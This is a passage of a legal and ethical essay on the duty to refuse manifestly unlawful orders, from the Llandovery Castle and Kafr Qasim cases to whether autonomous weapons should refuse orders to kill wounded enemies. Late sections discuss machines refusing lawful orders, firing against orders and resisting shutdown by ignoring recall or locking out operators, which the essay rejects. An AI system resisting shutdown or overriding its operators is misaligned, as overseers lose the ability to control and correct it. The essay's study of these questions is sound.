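Article 33 of the Rome Statute brought back a narrow excuse for people who commit crimes on orders. It applies only if the person was under a legal obligation to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The obligation is presumably a general duty to obey that superior, since few legal systems oblige anyone to obey an order to commit a crime and the excuse would otherwise almost never apply. The article also treats every order to commit genocide or crimes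 against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse matters mostly for war crimes. The Italian lawyer Paola Gaeta criticised Article 33 in 1999 as a retreat from customary law, which in her view never excused a crime because it was ordered.

Even where obeying an order is no excuse, it can reduce the soldier's sentence. A soldier whose commander threatens to shoot him if he refuses can plead duress, which is based on the threat rather than the order.

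### The *Llandovery Castle*

The best-known early judgment on these questions concerned men in lifeboats. On 27 June 1918 a German submarine under Commander Helmut Patzig torpedoed the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* in the Atlantic. The newspaper report *Leipzig Trials* gives some of the evidence heard three years later. Luminous markings identified her as a hospital ship, and she was in a zone that Germany had declared safe. Patzig nevertheless believed that she was carrying American flying officers, and he claimed to know exactly how many. His coxswain, Popitz, testified that he and Lieutenant Dithmar had advised against attacking. Patzig hesitated, consulted Dithmar and another lieutenant, Boldt, and then had two torpedoes fired, one of which sank the ship.

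Some of those on board got into lifeboats, and Patzig then ordered the submarine to fire on the boats, according to *In re Dithmar & Boldt*, a case summary by the legal publisher Quimbee. Another newspaper report, *A U-Boat Outrage*, includes testimony from a ship's officer named Chapman, whose boat was trying to pick up men from the water. Patzig fired his revolver to make it leave them, and the submarine then steered straight at the boat twice before Chapman hoisted a sail and escaped in the dark. Patzig had sent most of his crew below and stayed on deck with the two lieutenants. The crew commonly said that the officers had manned the guns. Patzig later asked his men to say nothing about what had happened and accepted full responsibility. Of the 258 people aboard the ship, 234 died, according to *War Criminals*, a 1922 newspaper report.

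After the war the Allies allowed Germany's supreme court, which sat in Leipzig, to try some suspects. Patzig had disappeared, so in July 1921 the court tried Dithmar and Boldt. The law seemed to favour them. A few weeks earlier the same court had acquitted Karl Neumann, another submarine commander, who had sunk the hospital ship *Dover Castle* on orders from the German Admiralty. The court's president had said that all civilised nations accepted that a subordinate was covered by his superior's orders. That June the British Attorney General, Sir Gordon Hewart, told the House of Commons that German law accepted superior orders as a defence unless the subordinate knew that the act was unlawful and that his superior knew it too (Hansard, 1921). He said that English law did not recognise this rule.

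The Leipzig court kept the rule but decided that Dithmar and Boldt fell outside it. It said a subordinate need not question his orders and can normally assume that they are legal, but not when everyone, including him, knows beyond doubt that the order is against the law. The court expected such cases to be rare but thought this was one of them. The law forbade killing unarmed enemies on land and shipwrecked people in lifeboats at sea, and this prohibition was simple and universally known. The lieutenants should therefore have refused. Neumann had been told that the enemy was misusing hospital ships, which if true might have made his attack a lawful reprisal. Nobody had told Dithmar and Boldt anything similar about the people in the lifeboats.

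The court convicted both men of helping Patzig to commit manslaughter and sentenced each to four years in prison. According to The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921), the court did not impose the hard labour the prosecutor had demanded, and it found manslaughter instead of murder because the firing had happened "on the impulse of the moment". That finding is hard to reconcile with the fact that Patzig first cleared the deck of witnesses. The court gave a better reason for leniency when it said that refusing a commander aboard a submarine would have taken unusual resolve, and that the two lieutenants' failure to do so was humanly understandable. It held that they had a duty to refuse and that their orders did not excuse them, but it reduced their punishment because of those orders.

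Boldt and Dithmar served very little of their sentences. Former U-boat officers helped Boldt escape, and by the end of January 1922 the same group had freed Dithmar too. Someone bribed Dithmar's warder, and he climbed the prison wall and jumped into a waiting car. Hansard (1922) records a member of parliament asking in February whether either man had been caught.

A British military court in Hamburg faced similar facts in 1945, when it tried the captain and four crew members of a submarine that had fired on the survivors of a Greek steamer, the *Peleus*. The defence argued that destroying the traces of the sinking was necessary to save the submarine. According to the ICRC's account, an officer named Lenz saw a sailor about to shoot, took the machine gun and fired it himself, because he thought the sailor unworthy to carry out such an order. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the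 law, accepted that no sailor carries a library of international law, but he thought that even someone of very limited intelligence would have known that an order to kill helpless survivors was unlawful. The court convicted all five.

### The black flag

The court in the *Llandovery Castle* case relied on everyone knowing that the act was illegal, but it gave little guidance on how to decide whether an order's illegality is that obvious. An Israeli military court gave the most quoted answer after the killings at Kafr Qasim.

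On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Sinai, a border police battalion under Major Shmuel Malinki prepared to enforce a curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian frontier. Malinki told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after five in the afternoon, when the curfew began. The village heads learned of the curfew only shortly beforehand, when many people were still away at work. One officer asked what should happen to those who came home late without knowing about it. Malinki replied with an Arabic phrase meaning "may God have mercy on them". At Kafr Qasim the police stopped villagers as they returned and shot nearly fifty people dead, including women and children. Officers in several neighbouring villages had received the same order but let people go home.

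In 1958 the court convicted Malinki and seven others. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it as a warning that it is forbidden. The illegality has to be visible to anyone who is not blind and revolting to anyone whose heart is not corrupt, so an illegality that only a lawyer could find does not meet this test. The longest sentence was seventeen years, but the authorities shortened the terms and all the men were free by 1960.

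Halevy's test has two parts, and whether the eye can see that an order is unlawful is more useful than whether the heart is revolted by it. Revulsion is a poor guide in war. Soldiers who hate the enemy may feel nothing when they kill him, and Captain Semrau seems to have been more revolted by the thought of leaving a wounded man alive than by killing him. Plenty of lawful orders ought to revolt people too, such as an order to bomb a barracks full of sleeping conscripts. The stronger evidence against the order at Kafr Qasim was that ordinary officers who had the same training and received the same order could see what was wrong with it.

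### How national standards differ

Grimal and Pollard compared the instructions that nine states give their forces, as groundwork for a proposal about when machines should refuse orders. They call the American and British standards narrow, because a soldier has only to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones. Under a British text, personnel must obey lawful commands and "must not obey unlawful commands". Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's General Counsel, wrote in a 2020 memorandum, *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, that all service members must refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war".

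Calling the British wording "narrow" is slightly misleading. It is narrow only in that a soldier has to consider nothing beyond the law. Taken literally, it forbids him to obey any unlawful order, however well hidden the illegality, which is stricter than Rule 154.

French regulations direct a soldier to the customs of war and the treaties that France has accepted. Under Australian guidance, a soldier who doesn't understand an order should ask for clarification and, if he can't get it, act within the law of war. Canada also tells its soldiers to ask, and defines a manifestly unlawful order as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person". One of its examples is an order to mistreat someone who has surrendered. The constitution of the Democratic Republic of the Congo goes further and releases people from obedience when an order manifestly violates human rights,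 public freedoms or morality.

Grimal and Pollard place Germany among the countries with the broadest grounds for refusing orders. A German soldier need not carry out an order that violates his own or another person's human dignity, that serves no military purpose, or that nobody could reasonably expect him to carry out. They trace this to German history, since from 1934 soldiers had sworn unconditional obedience to Hitler personally. But while German law allows a soldier to refuse an order that offends his dignity, it requires him to refuse one that would involve a crime. Germany's rule on which orders a soldier must refuse is therefore much closer to other countries' rules than the full list suggests.

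Two refusals connected with the Iraq war show how widely states differ on when a soldier may refuse an order but doesn't have to. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy with his American unit because he believed the war was illegal. The military judge would not let him present that defence, and he eventually left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major had refused to work on a computer project that might have supported the same war. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld his refusal on grounds of conscience, and the army had to find him other work. Both men objected to the war as a whole. Their cases don't affect the rule on an order to shoot a prisoner, which all nine states would treat as one a soldier must not obey.

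### Limited protection for the soldier who refuses

International law punishes a soldier for obeying a manifestly unlawful order, but no treaty contains a general rule against punishing him for refusing one. Draft Article 77 of Additional Protocol I would have prohibited punishing anyone for refusing an order that would amount to a grave breach if carried out. According to Grimal and Pollard, it failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. A 2006 convention does prohibit punishing anyone who refuses an order to carry out an enforced disappearance, but it covers only that crime.

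The draft would have covered many orders to kill a wounded enemy, since wilful killing is a grave breach. Its failure did not make refusal a crime. A state that binds its soldiers by Rule 154 can hardly punish them for obeying it without contradicting itself, and in most armies disobedience is an offence only if the order was lawful. But a soldier who refuses depends on his own country's courts agreeing with him, perhaps a year later, when the wounded man's body is long gone. Until then he has to live with his unit. Grimal and Pollard include loyalty to the group and fear of being called a coward among the pressures that make a reasonable person hesitate.

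Even reminding soldiers of the rule can be politically risky. NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026) reported that the charges against Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, included trying to punish Senator Mark Kelly for a video telling service members that they can refuse illegal orders. The video if anything understated the law, because soldiers must refuse an order that is clearly illegal.

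### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

The impeachment charges also covered an attack that closely resembles the firing on the lifeboats. On 2 September 2025, American forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that they said was carrying drugs. The strike killed nine people and left two survivors clinging to the wreckage. A second strike killed both of them, about 45 minutes later according to the impeachment resolution, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Kept His Job After House Republicans Voted To Look Away*. The attack was the first in a campaign that had killed at least 240 people by late October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026).

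What Hegseth ordered is disputed. The Washington Post, citing seven people with knowledge of the strike, reported that he had told a military leader to kill everyone on board. Hegseth called the report "fake news", according to the news digest *A US strike on a suspected drug boat*, and said that lawyers throughout the chain of command had approved the operations. The White House said in December 2025 that Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in charge of the operation, had ordered the second strike under authority from Hegseth. Lawmakers who heard Bradley in private that month said he denied receiving any order to kill everyone. Such an order, if the law of war applied, would have been a denial of quarter and unlawful before anyone fired. The second strike needs its own justification even if no such order was given.

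The Defense Department's Law of War Manual gives orders to fire upon the shipwrecked as an example of orders that a subordinate must refuse, saying they "would be clearly illegal". Patzig's order to fire on the lifeboats was plainly such an order.

The administration has offered two justifications. The White House said that the second strike was "in self-defense", to make sure that the boat was destroyed. On this account the target was the wreck, much as the pilot in the Apache case first thought his target was the truck. This justification requires that the wreck still had some military value after the first strike, and it does not explain what danger the wreck posed to anyone. CBS News' *U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* attributed the second justification, that the men may not have been out of the fight, to the Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress.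 This is the right kind of argument, because a shipwrecked man who keeps fighting loses his protection. But it needs evidence of a hostile act, and the fact that two men were alive and holding on to debris is not such evidence.

Whether there was any armed conflict is also disputed. President Trump says that the United States is in one with Latin American cartels. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) applies the rules for law enforcement and calls the killings extrajudicial executions. Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The answer is crucial to the first strike, since only the law of war could permit American forces to kill suspected smugglers who were threatening nobody at the time. It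 matters much less to the second, because in peacetime the survivors would have been criminal suspects in the water, whom nobody may kill unless they pose an imminent threat to life. Some legal scholars told the Associated Press that killing them would have been illegal with or without an armed conflict.

The official inquiries have not yet addressed that issue. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether the strikes followed the military's six-phase targeting procedure, but not of whether they were legal. In June members of Congress were still demanding the unedited video of the first attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (2026). The military paused the campaign late that month and resumed it in August with new guidance that covers how to identify boats but not what to do about survivors.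 The Pentagon's count of civilians killed in 2025 left out the boat strikes, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

On 10 November 2026 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send the impeachment articles to a committee, which ended the effort for that Congress. Trump called the result an exoneration. Outlook India's *Pete Hegseth Impeachment* pointed out that the vote did not examine the allegations or make any finding on Hegseth's conduct. By then the facts of the second strike were largely public, but no American inquiry had published a conclusion about whether the people who carried it out should have refused.

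### An order to shoot a wounded man

Suppose a commander watching a video feed tells a gunner, "He's wounded, he's just lying there. Shoot him." The gunner can see the same man on his own screen, alone and with no weapon nearby.

A soldier usually has good reason to trust a doubtful order, because his commander may know more than he does. If he is ordered to fire on what looks like an ordinary farmhouse, he can suppose that someone has seen a machine gun inside. The gunner here has little of that reason left, because his commander has stated the fact that suggests the man is protected and mentioned nothing that would end that protection. The gunner sees the same on his own screen.

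The order is manifestly unlawful under Rule 154, so the gunner must refuse. If he fires, he fails at least the last condition of Article 33, and almost certainly the one about knowledge. The Leipzig court's reasoning applies directly, because the ban on killing a helpless enemy is about as simple and well known as any rule of war. American, Canadian and German soldiers would also have to refuse under their own standards. The order may still count in the gunner's favour at sentencing, as it did for Dithmar and Boldt.

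An order to kill a wounded man is not always unlawful, however, because a wounded man who can still fight is a lawful target. The case is unclear if he is moving towards a rifle within reach. It is also unclear if the gunner cannot see the man and the commander says he is still shooting at another squad, because the gunner then has to rely on a report that would make the attack lawful if true. The belief that the man is wounded may also be only a guess, based on seeing him stumble and drop behind a wall. Or the order may be to hit a vehicle that the man is lying beside, which brings in the separate law on incidental harm.

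In most of these situations the gunner should ask the commander, as the Australian and Canadian guidance says. If the man's hand is closing on the rifle, there may be no time to ask, and the gunner may fire. If there is time, and the commander's answer includes no hostile act and no sign that the man can still fight, the gunner no longer has any doubt and must refuse. The gunner must still refuse if the commander answers that the man was laying bombs, that he will be back next month, or that he is in agony, because none of these makes it lawful to kill him.

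The Apache pilot's position was less clear than this gunner's. The pilot knew that the man was wounded and, after the correction, that the man was a target, but the transcript does not show whether he knew that the man could no longer fight. Without evidence that he knew this, a court could not safely find that the order was manifestly unlawful to him, though he had more than enough reason to ask before firing.

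## Does the duty to refuse carry over to a weapon?

The Apache pilot had a legal duty separate from his commander's, and a court could have tried him for breaching it. A court could not try an autonomous weapon for firing on the same man, because a weapon has no legal duties. Replacing the pilot with a machine therefore removes one of the two people legally required to prevent an unlawful killing. A built-in refusal rule might prevent some of these killings, but somebody would have to decide to include it, and it is not obvious that the law requires anyone to.

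### Whom the law addresses

The law of war binds states, armed groups and individual people. The US Defense Department states in its Law of War Manual that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, and that an inanimate object could not have an obligation. In the Department's view, the law does not require an autonomous weapon to be able to determine whether its target is lawful. The people who use the weapon must make sure that it attacks only lawful targets, which they may do by choosing carefully where and when to use it. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons endorsed a similar principle, that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

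The pilot's duty must therefore become duties of the people around the weapon. The state must not field a weapon it cannot use lawfully in the fighting it expects, and its reviewers must check this beforehand. Officers who write target profiles and engineers who code them may share in a crime if they knowingly include men who are out of the fight. A commander must not send the weapon where he knows it will fire on the wounded, and nobody may give it an order like "Hit him".

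None of these is a duty to refuse. Only someone who receives an order and could refuse it can have that duty. Once an autonomous weapon is in the air, there may be no such person.

Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, argued that a commander can be guilty of a war crime committed through an autonomous weapon, whatever the machine's moral status. His argument relied on a change in the law. Under an older rule, someone who committed a crime through another person counted as its perpetrator only if that other person was innocent, such as a child or a dupe. International criminal law abandoned this restriction. The German scholar Claus Roxin had developed a theory of crimes committed through other people after the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who used a bureaucracy of guilty people to carry out the Holocaust. The commander is therefore liable whether an autonomous weapon is more like a rifle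 or a guilty subordinate, so a court doesn't have to decide which.

Ohlin was less confident about recklessness. He expected many cases to involve commanders who took an unjustified risk without wanting anyone to die unlawfully, and international criminal law has no equivalent of manslaughter. An officer who orders a weapon to shoot a man he knows is helpless has committed a recognisable crime, but one who releases it over a field of casualties without asking whether it will fire on them might escape conviction.

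### What the present rules require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

A reviewer could reasonably ask how an autonomous weapon treats casualties. But on the usual reading of the article, a state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon. A rifle passes review even though someone could use it to shoot a prisoner. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon could pass without a refusal rule if its users could keep it away from protected people in normal use. States also conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish them, so outsiders rarely learn what the reviewers asked.

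Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023, deals more directly with design. Autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires something close to refusal when a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The weapon must then break off or get further input from the operator. This rule is meant to keep the weapon within its commander's intentions, so it does not address a commander who intends to kill a wounded man. For that case, the directive relies on a general instruction that people use these weapons in accordance with the law of war.

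No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The November 2026 review conference in Geneva of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, did not produce one. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the one reached in Geneva. The states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, the Turkish news site Anews reported, so it is still undecided whether it will be legally binding.

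The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. Under such a ban, a refusal rule would apply in far fewer cases. For now, each state decides whether its weapons will refuse any orders.

### The case for building refusal in

Arkin and colleagues asked whether a lethal autonomous robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answered with "an unequivocal yes". Their immediate reason was the American doctrine that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders. A robot is not a member of the armed forces, so the doctrine proves less than they suggest. It does show that no commander is entitled to have an unlawful order carried out. A designer who builds a weapon that won't carry out unlawful orders therefore doesn't deprive the commander of anything he had a right to, but it doesn't follow that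 the designer must build it that way.

A soldier's defence of superior orders depends on what he knew and believed, which a court can only infer. Arkin and colleagues pointed out that investigators could inspect the facts and rules stored in a robot if its designers had written them out explicitly. Responsibility would then fall on the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. Arkin and colleagues did not extend this argument to robots that learn, which today leaves out many robots. The developers of the drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia had trained it to recognise its targets, and nobody can read a trained recognition system's criteria in its code as they could read explicit rules.

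A machine also lacks many of the pressures that make refusal hard for people. Dithmar and Boldt would have had to defy their commander aboard a submarine, with nowhere to go afterwards. A weapon has no career, comrades or fear of a court martial. Grimal and Pollard wrote that soldiers refuse orders for three reasons, to prevent a wrong, to follow their consciences and to avoid harm to themselves. They thought that only the first could apply to a machine.

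Self-defence may matter even more. A soldier may shoot a wounded enemy early because he honestly fears the man is hiding a grenade. If the grenade destroys a robot, the army loses only equipment. Arkin and colleagues argued that robots never need self-defence as a justification for force, and that civilian lives should come before a robot's survival. The same reasoning supports waiting for better evidence about a casualty, at least when no friendly soldiers are nearby. But Arkin and colleagues admitted that nothing guarantees anyone will build weapons with this restraint.

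### Grimal and Pollard's staged test

Grimal and Pollard worked out a procedure for refusal called "robot rules of engagement". It would run either on the weapon or on a separate system that monitors orders. The software authenticates an order, then checks whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions to reduce it. Next, it compares the order with the rest of the law of war and with the state's own manuals and rules of engagement. The software keeps checking the attack while it is under way.

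If an order fails any check, the system responds in one of three ways. In "passive refusal", it reports the problem and allows the commander to give a similar order. In "active refusal", it rejects the order at once but will still accept similar ones. In "preventative refusal", it rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

In one of their scenarios, a computer at headquarters orders a humanoid robot to secure a block where there are many enemy fighters and to obtain information there about a suspected attack "by any means necessary". The robot can easily authenticate the orders, and securing the block raises the usual questions about targets and civilians. The order to obtain information is ambiguous because it could allow only lawful means or any means at all, so the robot should ask for clarification. If the order turns out to include torture, the robot must refuse, because in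 their view a soldier's duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders "must also apply" to an autonomous weapon.

Grimal and Pollard then consider a state whose own doctrine permits the abuse. Their example is the George W. Bush administration, which tried to narrow the definition of torture to justify harsh interrogations. They argue that a state may use its manuals to interpret treaties but not to weaken them, so the robot should still refuse. They are right in principle, but their answer requires the state to program its robots to disregard the state's own legal advice.

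The words "must also apply" are wrong as a statement of law, because the duty binds persons, but they make good sense as an instruction to designers. Even so, a designer who followed the procedure closely might still build a weapon that shot the man beside the truck. The order "Hit him" would pass authentication because it came from a real commander. The man could also pass a simple check for a military target, because he was an insurgent who had been laying a bomb. The checks on excessive harm and precautions concern civilians, and the transcript mentions none nearby. Only the comparison with the rest of the law would stop the shot. Grimal and Pollard suggest, in another scenario about a pilot in a dogfight, that this comparison might be unnecessary because events move so fast. A weapon that skipped it could kill the wounded even if it protected civilians.

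The remedy is to include whether the person is hors de combat in the check on the target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I supports this. People usually discuss it as a protection for civilians, but it also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking their target.

Grimal and Pollard's preference for passive refusal is a further weakness. They recommend it even for an order to launch nuclear weapons, because they expect strategic decisions to stay with humans. But a weapon that refuses passively only warns the commander, since it fires if he repeats the order. A soldier who is told twice to shoot a helpless man must refuse both times, because repeating the order doesn't make it lawful if the man has done nothing in the meantime.

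But their proposal goes too far in also having the software reject some lawful orders if it detects that the commander is acting out of revenge or fear. No army asks this much of its soldiers. An attack on a lawful target does not become unlawful because the officer who ordered it is angry, and if the software had to infer his motives, its refusals would be very hard to predict. The case for refusal is much stronger if it covers only orders that the law plainly forbids.

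### The 2007 survey

Moshkina and Arkin (2007), in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, asked people whether it was appropriate for a robot to refuse an unethical order from a human commander. Of the 430 people who gave usable answers, 59 per cent agreed, about half of them strongly. Another 25 per cent disagreed, including 16 per cent who disagreed strongly, and the rest were neutral or had no opinion. Support was lowest among people with policymaking experience, at 49 per cent. It was 60 per cent among those with military experience, who did not seem more worried than others about a robot disobeying orders.

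The sample was far from representative. Fifty-four per cent of the respondents had done robotics research, and most people had volunteered through announcements in places such as robotics newsletters, magazines and online groups. The researchers also wrote to 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 responded. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) described the typical respondent as an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology. Only 11 per cent were women. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged these problems and limited their statistical analysis to the roboticists, whom they thought they had sampled best.

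Respondents may also have read the word "unethical" in the question differently, one taking it to mean a massacre and another a breach of regulations. Moshkina and Arkin inferred that people may care more about a robot's ethical behaviour than about keeping it under human control. This reads too much into the answers, since someone can want a robot to hold its fire without wanting it to escape control in any other way. Many respondents did not want the weapon at all, with 56 per cent finding it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life.

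The answers about blame match the law less closely. When asked who would be responsible for an autonomous robot's lethal mistakes, 77 per cent of respondents assigned significant responsibility to senior military authorities, 71 per cent to the designer and 41 per cent to the robot, which cannot stand trial. If a real weapon killed a wounded man, a public that partly blamed the machine might put less pressure on the people who could be tried.

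### Does refusing an order take judgement?

To refuse an order, a soldier has to understand it, compare it with what he sees and decide to disobey. Grimal and Pollard quote the legal scholar Tetyana Krupiy, who wrote in 2017 that a person needs "agency" and "nuanced reasoning" to disobey an unlawful order. If she is right, a weapon cannot refuse an order the way a soldier does.

This objection is strong against the claim that a weapon has a duty to refuse, but weaker against building a rule into the weapon. The designers can do the moral reasoning in advance and program it not to fire on anyone it has classified as out of the fight. The weapon can follow that rule without understanding the reasons for it.

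Krupiy's point is stronger when deciding whether someone is out of the fight takes judgement. The man crawling away from the fight was a hard case even for lawyers with plenty of time, and a weapon may have only two seconds of poor video. But deciding whether to shoot him takes the same judgement as deciding whether to hold fire, so the objection counts at least as strongly against letting the weapon attack people at all.

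The philosopher Peter Asaro argued for a ban on autonomous weapons because the use of lethal force needs human judgement. *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (Fleischman, 2015) quotes him as saying that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to initiate lethal force unless a human determines, in each case, that the force is legitimate. This principle restricts starting attacks, so it allows a machine that only prevents them. It even allows a refusal rule on a weapon that needs a human decision for every shot.

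### Command and predictability

Commanders need weapons that do what they expect, and a weapon that can refuse orders might not. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a 2008 report for the US Navy, Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house that shelters insurgents. The robot's sensors detect children inside, and it refuses. They asked whether the officer's order or the robot's better view of the house should prevail, and who would be responsible for the outcome. They also thought that allowing robots to refuse orders might lead soldiers to refuse more often.

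An order to kill a wounded man who is out of the fight raises fewer of these difficulties. The attack on the house might be lawful even with children inside, if the military advantage were great enough, so a refusal could block a legitimate order, but attacking the wounded man is always unlawful while he remains out of the fight. Soldiers must already refuse such an order, so a robot that refused it would do no more than is required of them. A weapon with a narrow rule may even be more predictable than a pilot, since its designers can tell the commander before the mission which orders it will not carry out.

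Mistakes are the more serious drawback. The weapon might classify a man as a casualty when he is lying down to aim, or fail to detect that a wounded man has reached his rifle. Nearby soldiers who rely on it for protection could then die because it held fire.

People have drawn opposite lessons about such mistakes from one disaster. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after the ship's crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their procedure might have detected the signal identifying the plane and prevented the launch. Fleischman blames the disaster partly on an elementary software error in the way three ships shared radar data, and on people's tendency to believe computer output. An automatic check could well have helped if it had used the aircraft's own signal, but with the faulty shared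 data it would probably have repeated the crew's mistake and made them more confident in it.

Grimal and Pollard also compare refusal to the anti-stall system on an aircraft, which corrects a pilot who has raised the nose too far. They call this kind of intervention "nothing but a positive", though they say in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max.

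Fear of an unreliable machine also figured in a 2026 dispute over who may limit the military's use of AI. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Defense Department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Department wanted them for "all lawful purposes". In March the Department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A federal court in California found one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable for the Department to fear that lives might be lost if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies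 Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published in mid-November, reports that Anthropic has challenged that ruling. The dispute is about whether a supplier may restrict lawful uses. Killing a disabled enemy is unlawful, so a state would give up no lawful use by building a rule against it into its own weapons.

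### Withholding fire, firing and resisting shutdown

A weapon can refuse an order by doing nothing, whereas an anti-stall system takes over part of the flying. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a software governor that replaces a forbidden lethal response with a "null response", so the weapon does not fire. The governor also alerts the operator to the possible violation, and the commander keeps control of everything except that shot.

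"Disobedience" could also describe a weapon that fires against orders. It might continue an attack after its commander tells it to stop, because its rules still list the target as one it must destroy. It might fire on its own side to prevent a massacre. A weapon might also resist shutdown, for instance by ignoring a recall signal or locking out the operator. People uneasy about robots refusing orders may have these possibilities in mind.

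The argument for withholding fire does not support either of them. It depends on the law, which forbids killing a disabled man and never requires anyone to kill an enemy who might be disabled. A mistaken refusal may have terrible consequences, but the weapon has not attacked a protected person. If the weapon fires against orders, a mistake can itself be an unlawful killing. For example, the commander may have called off the attack because the enemy has just surrendered, which the weapon may be unable to detect.

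Rule 154 obliges a soldier to disobey the order, but it does not authorise him to shoot the officer who gave it. Some legal systems might let him use force to save a prisoner's life. That permission would come from the law on defending other people, and extending it to a machine would need a separate argument. Grimal and Pollard come close to this in a footnote, where they imagine software acting as a kind of military police officer, with guidance on using force to arrest friendly soldiers. They do not defend the idea there, and their case for refusal cannot justify it.

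The argument does not support resisting shutdown, because a weapon that is off cannot shoot the wounded man. An operator might switch it off, remove the refusal rule and restart it, but engineers can guard against this by locking the rule against unauthorised changes and recording every change. Neither safeguard requires the weapon to resist shutdown. Directive 3000.09 also adopts the Department's principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A refusal rule is easier to accept when people can switch the weapon off, since anyone who thinks it has made a mistake can stop relying on it.

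### The "ethical smoke-screen"

Fleischman argues that nobody should build autonomous weapons that can kill, and that research on an ethical governor is immoral because it serves as an "ethical smoke-screen" for developing them. He thinks engineers have a duty to condemn this work and refuse to take part. He also thinks that robotic weapons make war easier to start by making its losses seem smaller, and that they reduce the respect between enemies that comes from sharing the same risks. A weapon that never fired on a wounded man could still do both kinds of harm.

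His concern about respectability is reasonable. Many people would more readily support a weapon with an ethical governor than one without. A manufacturer could advertise a weapon that "refuses unlawful orders" before anyone had tested whether it could recognise a casualty, and a government could use the same claim to oppose a ban.

But armies do not seem to have waited for that reassurance. Armies in Ukraine began using autonomous drones because jamming cuts radio links, and none of the accounts of these drones mentions an ethical governor. If armies will deploy such weapons anyway, leaving out the refusal rule only removes a possible protection for wounded soldiers. Someone can also support a ban and still want a refusal rule in any weapon the ban fails to stop, just as someone can oppose a war and still want both sides to spare prisoners.

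Fleischman could answer that this underrates how much engineers can achieve by refusing together. That may be true of a small field that depends on a few specialists, but it is less plausible for drones whose makers can use cheap cameras and widely available software. His objection is most persuasive as a warning about timing. A government should not cite a refusal rule as a reason to field an autonomous weapon until tests show that the rule works.

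### The state that leaves it out

A government that intends to commit atrocities will not build weapons that refuse orders to commit them. Grimal and Pollard accept that each state would adapt their procedure to its own practice, and they note that some states may want software that ensures subordinates follow orders. If such a state replaces its soldiers with autonomous weapons, it also removes the people who might have disobeyed.

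Ohlin describes the Borkum Island case, in which German forces captured the surviving crew of an American bomber that had crashed on the island in 1944. They marched the prisoners through the streets, where soldiers and civilians beat them, and the prisoners were finally shot at the city hall. To argue that all the participants were guilty, an American prosecutor at the trial compared them to cogs and said that the wheel of murder "could not turn without all the cogs". But if a killing needs many people, any of them may also be able to obstruct it by refusing. An autonomous weapon reduces the number of people needed, so some of these chances to obstruct a killing could be lost.

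Officers in villages near Kafr Qasim saved lives by refusing Major Malinki's order. If he had given it to machines with no refusal rule, they would have enforced it in every village.

Supporters of refusal can reply that human conscience is an unreliable safeguard. Dithmar and Boldt obeyed, and so did the crew members who fired on the survivors of the *Peleus*. Surveys of soldiers' conduct also give reasons not to rely on conscience alone. Murderous governments are not the only danger, since the order in the Apache case came from within an army whose state officially accepts the rule. A refusal rule would be most useful in armies like that, where the government wants its forces to obey the law but cannot control every order its commanders give.

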